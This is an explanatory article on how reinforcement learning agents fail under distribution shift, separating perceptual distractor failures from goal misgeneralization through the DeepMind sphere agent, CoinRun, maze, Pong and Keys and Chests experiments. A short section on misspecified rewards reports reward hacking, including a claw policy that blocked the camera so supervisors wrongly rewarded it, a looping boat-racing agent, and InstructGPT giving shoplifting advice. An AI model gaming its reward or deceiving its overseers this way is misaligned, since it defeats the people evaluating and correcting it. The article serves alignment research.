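# Perceptual Distractor Failures and Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning Agents

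## Two ways a trained agent can fail in new conditions

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for what it does, and gradually adjusts itself to collect more reward. An agent that does well in training can still do badly in two ways when conditions change. In a capability failure, the agent stops acting competently. One cause is a distractor, a part of the agent's input that is irrelevant to the task but changes what its neural network detects. The resulting loss of competence is called a perceptual distractor failure. In goal misgeneralization, the agent remains competent but pursues something other than what its designers intended, even though the reward in training was correct.

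### The sphere-visiting agent

An agent built at DeepMind has failed in both ways. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, trained it in a simulated three-dimensional world of bumpy ground, obstacles and coloured spheres. For each episode (one run of the game from start to finish), the simulator draws a new correct cyclic order for the spheres and does not reveal it to the agent. The first sphere the agent enters always earns +1. After that, a correct next sphere earns +1 and a wrong one earns −1. After a mistake, the sphere the agent has just entered becomes its new starting point. Either direction round the cycle counts as correct, so a random guess at the whole order of five spheres has a one in twelve chance of being right.

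Guessing the order is therefore inefficient, as DeepMind (2022) noted when it presented the work. The agent can learn the order more efficiently from an "expert", a scripted bot in the simulator that visits the spheres in the correct order. The expert appears and disappears during training episodes, so the agent has to remember what it has seen. By the end of training, the agent follows the expert, remembers the route and continues alone when the expert disappears.

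The agent's observation is the information it receives at each moment. Here it consists mainly of the returns from a 14-by-14 grid of simulated laser rays, not a camera picture. Each ray gives the kind of object it hit, the distance and, for spheres, the colour. The agent also observes its own past reward. Its policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions, in this case moving, turning, jumping and crouching. The network has separate outputs for the actor, which chooses the actions, and the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The training algorithm uses the critic's estimate to improve the actor.

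The training distribution is the range of situations an agent meets in training and how often each occurs. For the sphere agent, it included many world sizes and obstacle densities, but only near-perfect experts. A distribution shift is any difference between those situations and the ones the agent meets later.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested the trained agent under two such shifts. They first flipped its observations vertically, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. They then restored the normal view and replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", a bot that always goes to a wrong next sphere. The agent followed it, avoiding obstacles as well as before, but lost points at one sphere after another.

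An agent that does nothing or acts at random usually scores 0 or 1, but the agent that followed the anti-expert scored well below zero. An agent that follows the anti-expert exactly gets +1 for the first sphere and −1 for every sphere after it, so visiting eight spheres gives it a score of −6. The agent's skill at navigating made its score worse, because an agent that could not find its way would not have reached enough spheres to lose that many points.

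The agent had the information to do better, since its observations included each penalty. If it had learned the intended goal of visiting the spheres in the correct order, it would have followed the anti-expert to the second sphere, observed the −1 penalty and started exploring. Instead, it had learned a proxy goal, which is a goal that earns high reward in training because it coincides with the intended one. The proxy goal here was to copy the expert, which coincided with visiting the spheres in the correct order as long as the expert was reliable.

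This proxy goal is hard to describe precisely. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, a blog post by Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) on the experiment, described it as following the other agent. But Bhoopchand and colleagues had already run a test in which the bot showed a wrong route for half an episode and then vanished, and their agent kept tracing the wrong route alone. "Imitate the demonstration", the wording in the later paper, fits that behaviour better. It is still unclear whether the agent remembers a path across the ground or an order of spheres, and Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledged that their evaluation could not distinguish the two.

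Nobody designed the sphere world to produce this failure. The follow-up post *More examples of goal misgeneralization* reports that it appeared without adjustment, whereas some of the research team's other demonstrations needed a lot of adjustment before they worked cleanly. The sphere agent is therefore stronger evidence that the failure can arise in ordinary research than a purpose-built demonstration would be, though a single case cannot establish how often it does.

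### Why a low score is not a diagnosis

An agent's score does not reliably show which type of failure occurred. For the two shifts that Shah and colleagues tried in the sphere world, a score near zero did indicate a broken agent, and one far below zero a misdirected agent. But even in that world, a capable navigator that ignored the bot and tried different orders for itself would lose points until it found the right order, although it had the intended goal. In a game without penalties, the score is less informative still, because both failures can produce the same score.

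CoinRun is such a game, and many of the experiments on goal misgeneralization use it. It is a two-dimensional platform game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent sees the game as an image of 64 by 64 pixels. A program generates the levels, and there are far too many for the agent to succeed by memorising sequences of moves. The agent receives a reward of 10 for touching the coin, which ends the episode, and no reward for anything else. In the training levels used in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), the coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

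Langosco and colleagues' slides for the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) compare two failures of a CoinRun agent. In the first, the researchers change the contrast of the image but keep the level and the coin as they were in training, and the agent loses its ability to play. In the second, the image is normal but the coin is somewhere else in the level. The agent clears the obstacles, generally ignores the coin and reaches the right-hand end. The slides give no scores for the contrast example, so it illustrates a capability failure but doesn't show how much the contrast can change before an agent fails.

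Both kinds of failure can earn the same reward, so someone has to look at what the agent did to tell them apart. An agent earns 0 if it runs into an enemy and dies or gets stuck behind a crate. It also earns 0 if it crosses the entire level and waits at the far wall until the episode times out, an outcome shown in videos on the website for *Goal Misgeneralization*. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted the two outcomes separately. They treated dying or getting stuck as a failure of capability, and missing the coin but reaching the end of the level as goal misgeneralization.

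Flipping the view and altering the contrast are crude interventions because they distort everything the agent sees. A distractor adds or changes something that should not matter, but leaves the information needed to play well in the image. The agent may stall or die in either case, but a distractor failure is easier to confuse with a wrong goal because that information is still available. An agent that walks past a coin may have failed to detect it, or may have detected it and had no tendency to move toward it.

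### Misspecified rewards

An agent may also pursue the wrong goal because its designers rewarded the wrong thing. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards do not match the designer's actual preferences, and they define reward hacking as gaining high reward by exploiting the mismatch. In one of their examples, a policy being trained to grab a ball with a claw learned instead to place the claw between the camera and the ball. This looked like grasping, so the human supervisors rewarded it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent in a boat-racing game that repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

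The claw and the boat scored well on their training reward. The CoinRun agent at the far wall gets no reward, and the sphere agent following the anti-expert gets negative reward. This suggests checking whether the training reward favours the unwanted behaviour. If it does, the reward is at fault, but if it doesn't and the agent is plainly competent, goal misgeneralization is more likely.

Shah and colleagues make the same point using three objectives: the one designers intend, the scoring function they write down, and the one that best describes the system's behavior. Reward misspecification is a gap between the intended objective and the scoring function. Goal misgeneralization is a gap between the scoring function and the objective that best describes the behavior, and it arises because the training data are compatible with more than one goal. Many researchers call the first gap outer misalignment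 and the second inner misalignment.

The check is easy to run on a video game, where anyone can look up the reward, but harder when people supply the rewards. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. This could be goal misgeneralization, but the raters had been told to put helpfulness ahead of the other two criteria during training, so they might well have rewarded the answer. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* proposes settling the matter by asking whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal. InstructGPT's developers, when asked, guessed that the raters would have disagreed, so the case remains unclassified. The paper predicts that such questions will become harder as systems grow more complicated.

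Researchers also disagree about how much the word "specification" should cover. DeepMind (2020) used "task specification" broadly, to include the main reward, any auxiliary rewards, and the choice of training environment. In that sense, the sphere agent arguably had a faulty specification, because it trained only with reliable experts and a side objective pushed its network to predict where its partner was. Shah and colleagues use the word only for the scoring function, which was sound in this case because the agent never received reward for following its partner.

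The narrower usage seems preferable because it points to the right fix. The sphere reward already penalised what the agent did, so the reward didn't need correcting. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggested training with a wider range of partners, including noisy experts and experts whose objectives differ from the agent's.

### Where the terms come from

The distinction predates these experiments. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) examines trained networks that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective, and when that objective would differ from the one used to select the network. Mikulik, one of the co-authors, then published *2-D Robustness* (2019), a short note on a framing that came out of the project. He observed that people usually treat robustness as one quantity, the degree to which a system keeps working outside its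 training distribution, and proposed two axes instead, roughly capabilities and alignment. A system that is weak on the first breaks in a new situation, while one that is strong on the first but weak on the second achieves something its designers did not want.

More robustness is therefore not always an improvement, though the single scale hides this. Mikulik suggested that for some systems, total confusion in new situations might be preferable to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. He also conceded that the single scale is easier to apply, because anyone can compute the drop in performance, while his two axes had no obvious measurement. In the comments, a reader called William_S proposed inferring a reward function from the agent's behaviour in the new situation, training a fresh system on that reward, and counting how many training steps it needs to match the original agent. The count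 would measure competence regardless of whether the goal was the right one.

The names took longer to settle than the idea. Langosco and colleagues used "objective robustness failure" in an earlier version of their paper, then adopted "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues, while Bhoopchand and colleagues used "objective misgeneralisation". The newer term also requires a weaker assumption. Hubinger and colleagues had in mind a network that searches using an explicitly represented objective, whereas Shah and colleagues require only that the system behave as though it were pursuing a goal. Researchers still use several names for the other failure, including "capability misgeneralization", "capability generalization failure" and, in the ICML slides, "capability failure".

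Ngo and colleagues give a reason to distinguish the two failures, whichever does more damage. Suppose an agent plans with two learned components, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that scores those outcomes. Better predictions should make the agent less likely to act incompetently in unfamiliar situations. But if the scoring component is systematically biased, better predictions also make the agent better at reaching the wrong outcome.

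## How irrelevant inputs break perception

An agent that plays from images has to detect what is in an image before it can choose a sensible action. A perceptual distractor failure starts at this detection stage, and the error affects everything the network computes afterwards. To find the error, researchers have to trace how the network processes an image.

### From pixels to an action

In 2020, a team at OpenAI did this for a network it had trained on CoinRun for around two billion timesteps. The network receives a single image at each timestep and has no memory of earlier ones, so two small squares in the top left corner show the agent's speed by their shade.

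The image first passes through five convolutional layers. The first layer scans it for small visual patterns, and each later layer responds to combinations of the patterns the previous one found. A feature is a pattern that part of a layer has learned to respond to. The team found most of the recognisable features in the third layer, where separate parts responded to coins, buzzsaws, enemies and the ends of platforms.

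The remaining layers turn the features into ten numbers. Nine are the actor's output and set the probabilities of the nine possible actions. The tenth is the critic's estimate, which in CoinRun is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level, discounted slightly for the time it will take. The actor and the critic use the same features, so a false detection can distort both.

An irrelevant input can cause errors in three ways. An unfamiliar background can change the features throughout the image. A distractor can hide an object or make it resemble a different one. Finally, the policy may have learned during training to depend on an irrelevant cue that later changes.

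### Unfamiliar backgrounds

The Distracting Control Suite is a common test of how agents handle unfamiliar backgrounds. The agent controls a simulated body that has to run, walk or hop. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) describes the suite as playing natural videos behind the body, changing the body's colour and moving the camera. These changes do not affect how the body has to move.

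A network trained against one plain background has had little reason to separate the body from what is behind it. *GIRL* (2026) gives a condition that a more reliable network would meet. Let $o_t$ be the image at time $t$, let $o'_t$ be the same image with a different background, and let $\Phi$ be the encoder, the part of the network that converts images into features. The condition is

$$\|\Phi(o_t) - \Phi(o'_t)\| \ll \|\Phi(o_t) - \Phi(o_{t+k})\|$$

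The left side is how far the features move when only the background changes, and the right side is how far they move when the body changes posture over $k$ timesteps. According to *GIRL*, this condition holds for DINOv2, an image network pretrained on photographs. *GIRL* argues that it fails for DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning agent that learns its features by reconstructing images pixel by pixel, because those features mix the body with the background. A new background would then change the agent's internal estimate of its situation even if the body had not moved.

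*Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) tested LAPO, a method that infers actions from unlabelled video, with visual distractors. Video backgrounds cut its performance by a factor of 2.7, and adding colour and camera changes increased the factor to 4.4.

Researchers can attribute a loss like this to the distractors only if they keep everything else the same. *Segment to Focus* (2026) records expert agents that read the body's state directly instead of using images, then renders each moment twice, once with a clean background and once with distractors. Both recordings contain the same movements, so any difference in what a method learns comes from how it handles the distractors.

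A distractor can also hide information the agent needs. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* points out that background or camera motion can overlap with the agent's own movement and obscure its state. The necessary information is then missing from the image, so even a better encoder could not recover it from that image alone.

### Objects hidden or mistaken for others

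The OpenAI team's CoinRun agent failed about one level in 200, and the team traced some of these failures step by step. In one, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent had no memory of the buzzsaw, so it drifted too far to the right, and the buzzsaw came back into view too late to avoid. In another, the platform where the agent was going to land dropped below the edge of the image, and the agent fell short. Neither failure suggests that the agent was aiming for anything other than the coin.

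The team also searched for false detections, which it called hallucinations. It picked out moments when an action went much better or worse than the critic had predicted, then checked which features had contributed to the prediction. At one such moment, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background was next to a wall, and the network treated it as a coin. The critic's estimate of success rose from 95% to 98%. At another, the agent was crouching against a mottled background, and the network detected its grey-blue body as a buzzsaw. The estimate fell from 94% to 85%. The image also contained a real buzzsaw, but the false one caused most of the drop.

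Each error lasted a single timestep, and neither affected the agent's behaviour. The actor chooses its next action from a new image, so a momentary error has little time to do harm. A video that plays behind the agent for a whole episode is more dangerous because it can cause errors at every step.

The team suspected that the network identifies objects from small configurations of pixels. This method would work well on the game's narrow range of images, and it would explain how the network could mistake a background shape for a coin.

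The hallucinations showed that features influence the critic, but not that the agent's behaviour depends on them. To test that, the team edited the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose that $v$ is the direction in the third layer's output that corresponds to buzzsaws. The team changed the next layer so that it first multiplies its input by

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\mathsf T}}{\|v\|^2}$$

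where $I$ is the identity matrix. This subtracts the part of the signal that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest as it was. The team made a separate edit for enemies moving left, then tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent failed, by cause.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
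| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common and left the other failures almost unchanged. The other edit also increased failures from enemies moving right, probably because enemies can change direction.

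The invisible buzzsaws in the last row are a control, showing how much worse the agent performs when it can't see buzzsaws at all. The edit caused only about two-fifths of that drop in performance, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. When the team repeated the edit to remove more of them, it could not get beyond about half the effect of full blindness without harming the agent's other abilities.

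The edited agent still runs, jumps, dodges enemies and collects coins, so an agent with a perceptual failure can look mostly competent. Someone watching it run into buzzsaws might wrongly conclude that it sees them but is indifferent to them.

### Cues that stop working

The OpenAI team also varied the number of training levels. Two agents trained on 100 levels completed over 99.9% of those levels but 62% and 64% of levels drawn from the full game. Two agents trained on 100,000 levels completed more than 99% of both their training levels and levels from the full game.

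The estimate of success from the network trained on 100 levels rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that the network had memorised how many timesteps were left. The features behind the estimate focused on irrelevant background objects, which were useful only in levels the agent had already seen.

Two researchers also judged what share of each network's features they could interpret. Their figures ranged from 4% to 53% for 100 training levels and from 70% to 96% for 100,000. The team treated these figures as only illustrative, because the judgements were subjective and the researchers could partly guess which network they were looking at.

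In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built an agent to play Pong, the Atari game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The agent receives a list of the objects on the screen, computes relations between them, such as distances, and chooses an action with a decision tree that a person can read. The tree showed that the agent was moving its paddle according to the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignoring the ball.

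This works because the computer opponent follows the ball with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball had a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers, so the paddle may have been the more reliable signal.

Delfosse and colleagues then hid the opponent's paddle while the opponent kept playing. Their readable agents and ordinary deep networks had both learned to beat the opponent, but with its paddle hidden, they dropped to the level of random play. Attribution maps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output, had not revealed this weakness. They had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected for an agent that was playing properly.

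Hiding a paddle also creates an image unlike any in training, which could disrupt the network for other reasons. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduced software that changes Atari games by overwriting their memory. In its "lazy enemy" version of Pong, the opponent stands still from the time it returns the ball until the agent hits it back. This test avoids the problem because everything still looks normal, but the opponent's paddle no longer indicates where the approaching ball is.

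An agent trained on normal Pong with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, won by an average of 16.0 points there but lost by 12.6 against the lazy enemy. Random play lost by 20.1. PPO agents trained against the lazy enemy won by 18.1, so the changed game is winnable.

More training did not solve the problem. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, trained PPO agents for 200 million frames, compared with 10 million in the earlier test. Their scores still fell from 18 in normal Pong to −15 against the lazy enemy. Four of the other five algorithms also went from winning to losing heavily. The exception was IMPALA, whose score fell only from 9 to 6, so dependence on the opponent's paddle is not inevitable.

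*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) suggested this problem before Delfosse and colleagues described it as previously unknown. The 2021 paper compared agents trained against an opponent that always tracks the ball with agents trained against one that tracks it only when it approaches. The first group won more, but the paper described them as unsuitable for matches against people because they appeared to use the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

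### Why a broken cue can cause incompetence

In training, the opponent's paddle in Pong was a good guide to earning reward, as was the right-hand end of the level in CoinRun. But the CoinRun agent still reaches the end of the level when the coin is moved, whereas the Pong agent mostly misses the ball when the paddle is no longer a reliable guide. This may be because the Pong agent uses its cue in place of the ball's position, while the CoinRun agent uses its cue in place of the goal.

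*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies robot policies that follow instructions. It uses $T$ for the task in the instruction, $U$ for the visual information needed to carry out the task, $Z$ for an irrelevant visual cue and $A$ for the action. The intended policy, $\pi(A \mid U, T)$, chooses actions from the visual information and the instruction. If each task always appears with its own cue in training, the robot may instead learn $\pi(A \mid U, Z)$, which uses the cue in place of the instruction. Because this policy still uses $U$, the robot can skilfully perform the wrong task when a cue appears with the wrong instruction.

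In Pong, the cue replaces part of $U$. The agent needs the ball's position to play, and it has been inferring that position from the opponent's paddle. When the opponent's paddle no longer tracks the ball, the agent has no other task to carry out skilfully. It moves its own paddle to the wrong place and loses the point.

A weakness of this explanation is that the agent's goal could be described as keeping its paddle level with the opponent's. Delfosse and colleagues call the failure goal misalignment, which would fit that description. Against the lazy enemy, the agent might be keeping the paddles level. The scores can't rule this out, but a record of the distance between the two paddles could. When the opponent is invisible, the agent has nothing to stay level with, so incompetence is the more natural description. Formal definitions of goal misgeneralization don't all classify the case the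 same way.

### Colour changes and what repairs them

Colour changes allow a cleaner comparison because they do not alter a game's rules. Blüml and colleagues trained agents on the original Atari games and tested them with new colours. In Boxing, making the agent's boxer red reduced the PPO agent's average score from 99 to −1. All six algorithms fell to between −7 and −1, while random play scored about 1. People who had practised for 10 to 15 minutes scored −2.75 in the original and −0.93 with the red boxer, so the change did not make the game harder for them.

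These agents receive greyscale images, so turning the boxer red changes its shade of grey. The new shade may also stand out less from the background, which would partly hide the boxer.

The remedy in this experiment was to give the network masks instead of the full image. A binary mask marks where the objects are and leaves out colour. The table compares PPO agents that received ordinary images with those that received binary masks.

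| Change | Images: original → changed | Masks: original → changed | Random play, changed game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, red boxer | 99 → −1 | 96 → 96 | 1 |
| Breakout, red blocks | 391 → 413 | 259 → 278 | 1 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 391 → 4 | 259 → 256 | 1 |
| Freeway, black cars | 31 → 25 | 33 → 33 | 0 |
| River Raid, new colours | 16,186 → 368 | 7,958 → 7,850 | 1,476 |

The masks removed almost all of the damage. The mask agents' lower original scores in Breakout and River Raid are hard to interpret because these agents trained for 40 million frames, while the image agents trained for 200 million.

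Masks are an idealised remedy because dedicated software already locates the objects in these games. A robot has to find them with a network that distractors can mislead. In *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning*, a version of LAPO with learned masks improved on ordinary LAPO by 50% with video backgrounds, but by only 26% once colour and camera changes were added. A version that represented each object separately, using features from DINOv2, improved on it by 50% and 52% in the same two settings. Neither version recovered all the performance lost to the distractors.

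Another approach is to change the training images. In Delfosse and colleagues' tests with *HackAtari*, a PPO agent scored 31.4 in ordinary Freeway and 24.6 when all the cars were the same colour. Training on the single-colour version raised the score on that version to 32.7. This shows that an agent can learn the recoloured game, but not that it would cope with a colour it had never seen.

Data augmentation aims at that broader ability by randomly varying the irrelevant parts of the image. *Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares its method with several that overlay random photographs on the training images. The correct action stays the same whatever the photograph, so features that depend on the background do not help the agent. The paper's method instead trains the agent in a clean environment for a million timesteps, then adapts it to the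 distracting one for another 100,000 or more. This requires access to the distracting environment before the agent has to perform there.

*World-Gymnast* (2026) uses an image-editing model to add irrelevant objects to the first image of 10% of a robot's training episodes, while keeping the task achievable. It then tests the robot on edited images that it did not see in training. A good score on the training images might mean only that the robot had memorised their distractors.

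Variation in training helps only if it covers whatever will change later. Training on 100,000 CoinRun levels taught the agent to handle new layouts, but the game contains only a handful of visual patterns. For cues like the opponent's paddle, training has to weaken the correlation between the cue and what it stands for. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studied language-model agents that learn to choose a tool because of superficial words in the prompt, and found that this largely disappeared when the correlation between cue and task fell below about 80%. That threshold may not apply to Pong, but the 99.6% correlation between the paddle and the ball gave the agent very little reason to watch the ball.

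### Recognising the failure from behaviour

The most obvious sign of a perceptual distractor failure is a score that falls towards that of random play. Blüml and colleagues measure this with

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M' - R') - (M - R)}{|M - R|}$$

where $M$ and $R$ are the scores of the agent and of random play in the original game, and $M'$ and $R'$ are their scores in the changed one. A value of −100% means that the agent has lost its entire advantage over random play. Their published scores give about −102% for the PPO agent in Boxing and −85% in Pong with the lazy enemy.

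The agent scored −108% on River Raid, worse than random play, after only the colours changed. In the sphere world, an agent scored far below random play because it was skilfully following a bad guide. The River Raid result shows that broken perception can also lead to such a score. A network that misreads its input may repeat the same bad action for an entire episode rather than act at random.

A second sign is that the errors depend on the distractor. In Breakout, the PPO agent played as well as usual with red blocks, but its performance collapsed when the paddle and ball were red. An agent competently pursuing some other goal should not lose its skill because the ball has changed colour. However, colour can itself become the goal, so experimenters need to check separately that the agent can detect the colours involved.

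Performance should also recover when the distractor is removed. Recovery is necessary for the diagnosis but not sufficient, since returning the coin to the right-hand end of a CoinRun level also restores the score of an agent that was only ever heading for that end. The agent's behavior while the change is in place is better evidence.

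## Agents that competently pursue the wrong thing

The CoinRun agent that runs past a moved coin received a correct reward throughout training. It goes to the wrong place because that reward was compatible with more than one goal.

### How a correct reward leaves the goal open

In CoinRun, one policy could go to the coin, wherever it is, and another could go to the right-hand end of the level. During training the coin is always at the right-hand end, so both policies earn the same reward, and reward alone cannot distinguish them.

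Shah and colleagues describe the general case. Let $f_\theta$ be the policy that a network computes when its weights are $\theta$, and let $s(f_\theta, D)$ be the policy's score on a set of situations $D$. Suppose that two settings of the weights both score well in training, but that

$$s(f_{\theta_1}, D_{\text{train}}) \approx s(f_{\theta_2}, D_{\text{train}}) \quad \text{and} \quad s(f_{\theta_1}, D_{\text{test}}) \gg s(f_{\theta_2}, D_{\text{test}})$$

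Training may produce either setting, depending partly on random effects such as the network's initial weights. The outcome also depends on inductive biases, which are the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to reach some solutions more readily than others.

Chance alone can change which feature of a goal object an agent learns to follow. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports on more than 1,000 agents trained in a simplified maze. Some followed different features even though their training differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. In the experiments below, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour across ten seeds, which suggests that inductive bias mattered more than chance.

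### Two necessary conditions

Langosco and colleagues suggest two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. One is that training is varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in new situations. Without that variety, agents tend to memorise sequences of moves, and so cannot competently pursue any goal in a new level.

OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* reports that CoinRun agents overfit substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels, meaning they played much better in those levels than in new ones. Some overfitting remained even with 16,000. Training on more levels makes an agent more skilful in new ones, but if the coin is in the same place in every training level, the agent may use that skill to reach that place even when the coin is elsewhere.

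The other condition is that a proxy goal correlates with the intended goal in training and diverges from it later. The agent earned high reward in training, so whatever it was pursuing must have tended to bring reward there. The proxy must also diverge later, because pursuing it does no harm while the two goals coincide.

Langosco and colleagues call these assumptions weak, meaning that they rule out few cases. Almost every real problem requires varied training, and complex environments contain many proxies. But the assumptions are not sufficient for goal misgeneralization. Training a CoinRun agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the end meets both, yet the agent could still have learned to go to the coin. Which goal it learns depends on which is easier for that network and training algorithm to learn.

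A proxy that uses simpler features should be easier to learn. To move right, a network only has to detect obstacles, but to go to the coin, it must also detect a small object and steer towards it.

Langosco and colleagues also expect agents to learn proxies that are denser than the intended goal, meaning an agent achieves them more often. An untrained agent acts almost at random and rarely completes a long task, so an intermediate result it reaches often gives it more to learn from. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness but produced people who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. A proxy can help an agent learn even if it misleads the agent later. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computation often earned more of the true reward when trained on a proxy.

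These are expectations about which proxies agents will learn. The experiments are consistent with them, but none varied a proxy's simplicity or density while holding everything else fixed. Langosco and colleagues left for future work the question of which proxies agents are most likely to learn.

### CoinRun with the coin moved

The experiments, from 2021 and 2022, were the first built to demonstrate goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. They used small networks that each took about 30 hours to train on one graphics processor. They show that the failure can happen, but they don't measure how often it happens in current systems. Later research has tried to predict the failure. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents from more than 100 training procedures, each tested in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

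Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with PPO for 200 million timesteps on 100,000 generated levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with new levels, and that version already put the coin at the far right of every level, so Langosco and colleagues did not have to modify the training game to produce a proxy. While the coin stayed there, nobody could observe whether an agent had learned to reach the coin or just to move right.

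For the test, the researchers put the coin at a random place that the agent could reach. The agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. They also tested the network from OpenAI's earlier study, in which one part of the third layer responded to coins. That agent also ran to the end unless it happened to hit the coin on the way.

Instead of learning to reach the end, the agent might have learned to move right or to approach the tall wall that stands beside the coin in training. Langosco and colleagues used a wall that the agent could pass through to distinguish between these two possibilities, and the result favoured moving right.

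### Coins collected by accident

Even when the coin is moved, it often lies on the agent's route, so the agent can collect it without aiming for it. The number of coins an agent collects therefore does not reliably show what its goal is.

Langosco and colleagues counted how often the agent died or stalled in levels like those used for training, where the coin is usually at the end. This shows how well the agent plays when little has changed. In test levels, where the coin's position is random, they counted how often the agent reached the end without the coin and so missed the reward. The two percentages come from different sets of levels, so their sum is not a total failure rate.

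To interpret the second rate, the researchers also needed to know how often an agent touches an object by accident while heading elsewhere. They estimated this incidental contact rate by working out how often an agent would capture an invisible coin. An agent that ignores coins should capture a visible one just as often.

The agent trained with the coin always at the end collected it somewhat more often than accident would explain, so "ignores the coin" is slightly too strong. The agent may have learned a weak tendency to approach coins that its tendency to move right usually overrides. Alternatively, seeing a coin may alter its movements in a way that happens to bring it into contact with the coin more often. The failure rates cannot distinguish these explanations.

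In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment as a comparison for their proprietary method. Their standard agent, also trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million timesteps, collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right did almost as well, collecting the coin in 55.50% of levels.

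The trained agent probably got further through the levels than the simple program, which could not avoid monsters or lava, and so passed more coins. Armstrong and colleagues thought this could plausibly account for all of the remaining 3.63 percentage points, so the difference does not show that the trained agent was drawn to the coin. They also watched the agent play, and in one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

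An invisible coin is a better baseline than a simple, clumsy program because it hides the coin without reducing the agent's skill. The comparison with an invisible coin suggests that seeing the coin had a small effect, while the comparison with the program doesn't settle whether it had any. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that their scores differ considerably from the earlier ones because the two teams used different baselines, so the percentages should not be compared directly.

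### Cheese that leaves the corner

In CoinRun, the agent could satisfy its proxy goal mostly by moving in one direction. Langosco and colleagues used a game where that is not possible for their first maze experiment. The agent is a mouse that has to reach a piece of cheese, and a program generates a new maze for each level. The mouse may have to go left or down to reach a place above it and to the right.

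The original game puts the cheese in a random place. The researchers changed it for training so that the cheese was always in the top right corner, then tested the agent on the original version. The agent found its way through mazes it had not seen, but it went to the top right corner and ignored the cheese.

Reaching the corner of an unfamiliar maze is clearer evidence of competence than running to the right, because an agent cannot do it by repeating one action or a memorised route. It must be working out a path from the walls in the image. The network had learned to navigate, but to the wrong location.

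The first maze experiment made the agent choose between an object, the cheese, and a position, the corner. A second experiment removed the position and made the agent choose between two visual cues, colour and shape.

### Too many keys

In CoinRun and in the maze with the fixed cheese, the proxy always coincided with the intended goal during training. Keys and Chests, a game Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019, instead tests whether an agent will pursue a useful step towards the goal for its own sake.

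The agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. When it touches a key, the key goes into its inventory. When it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the game removes one key. Only opening a chest earns reward.

In training there were twice as many chests as keys. With three keys and six chests, for example, the agent can open at most three chests, so the best strategy includes collecting every key. At test, Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio. With six keys and three chests, the agent needs only half the keys, and collecting the rest only delays its reward.

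The trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Langosco and colleagues describe its behavioural goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The goal "collect all the keys, then open the chests" would also fit much of this behaviour. Either way, the agent kept collecting keys after they had stopped being useful.

They suggest that the agent may have learned this proxy because it is less sparse than the intended goal. Opening a chest always requires a key, so an agent can never open more chests than it has picked up keys. Early in training, an agent wandering about will also pick up some keys without reaching a chest, so it picks up keys more often than it opens chests, and in training each key could lead to a reward.

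The failure is milder than in the other games because the agent still opens chests, but it is also harder to see in the score. Reward was much lower in the test levels than in training, but the two sets contain different numbers of objects, so the score alone does not show how much of the drop came from collecting unnecessary keys. The order in which the agent visits keys and chests is more informative.

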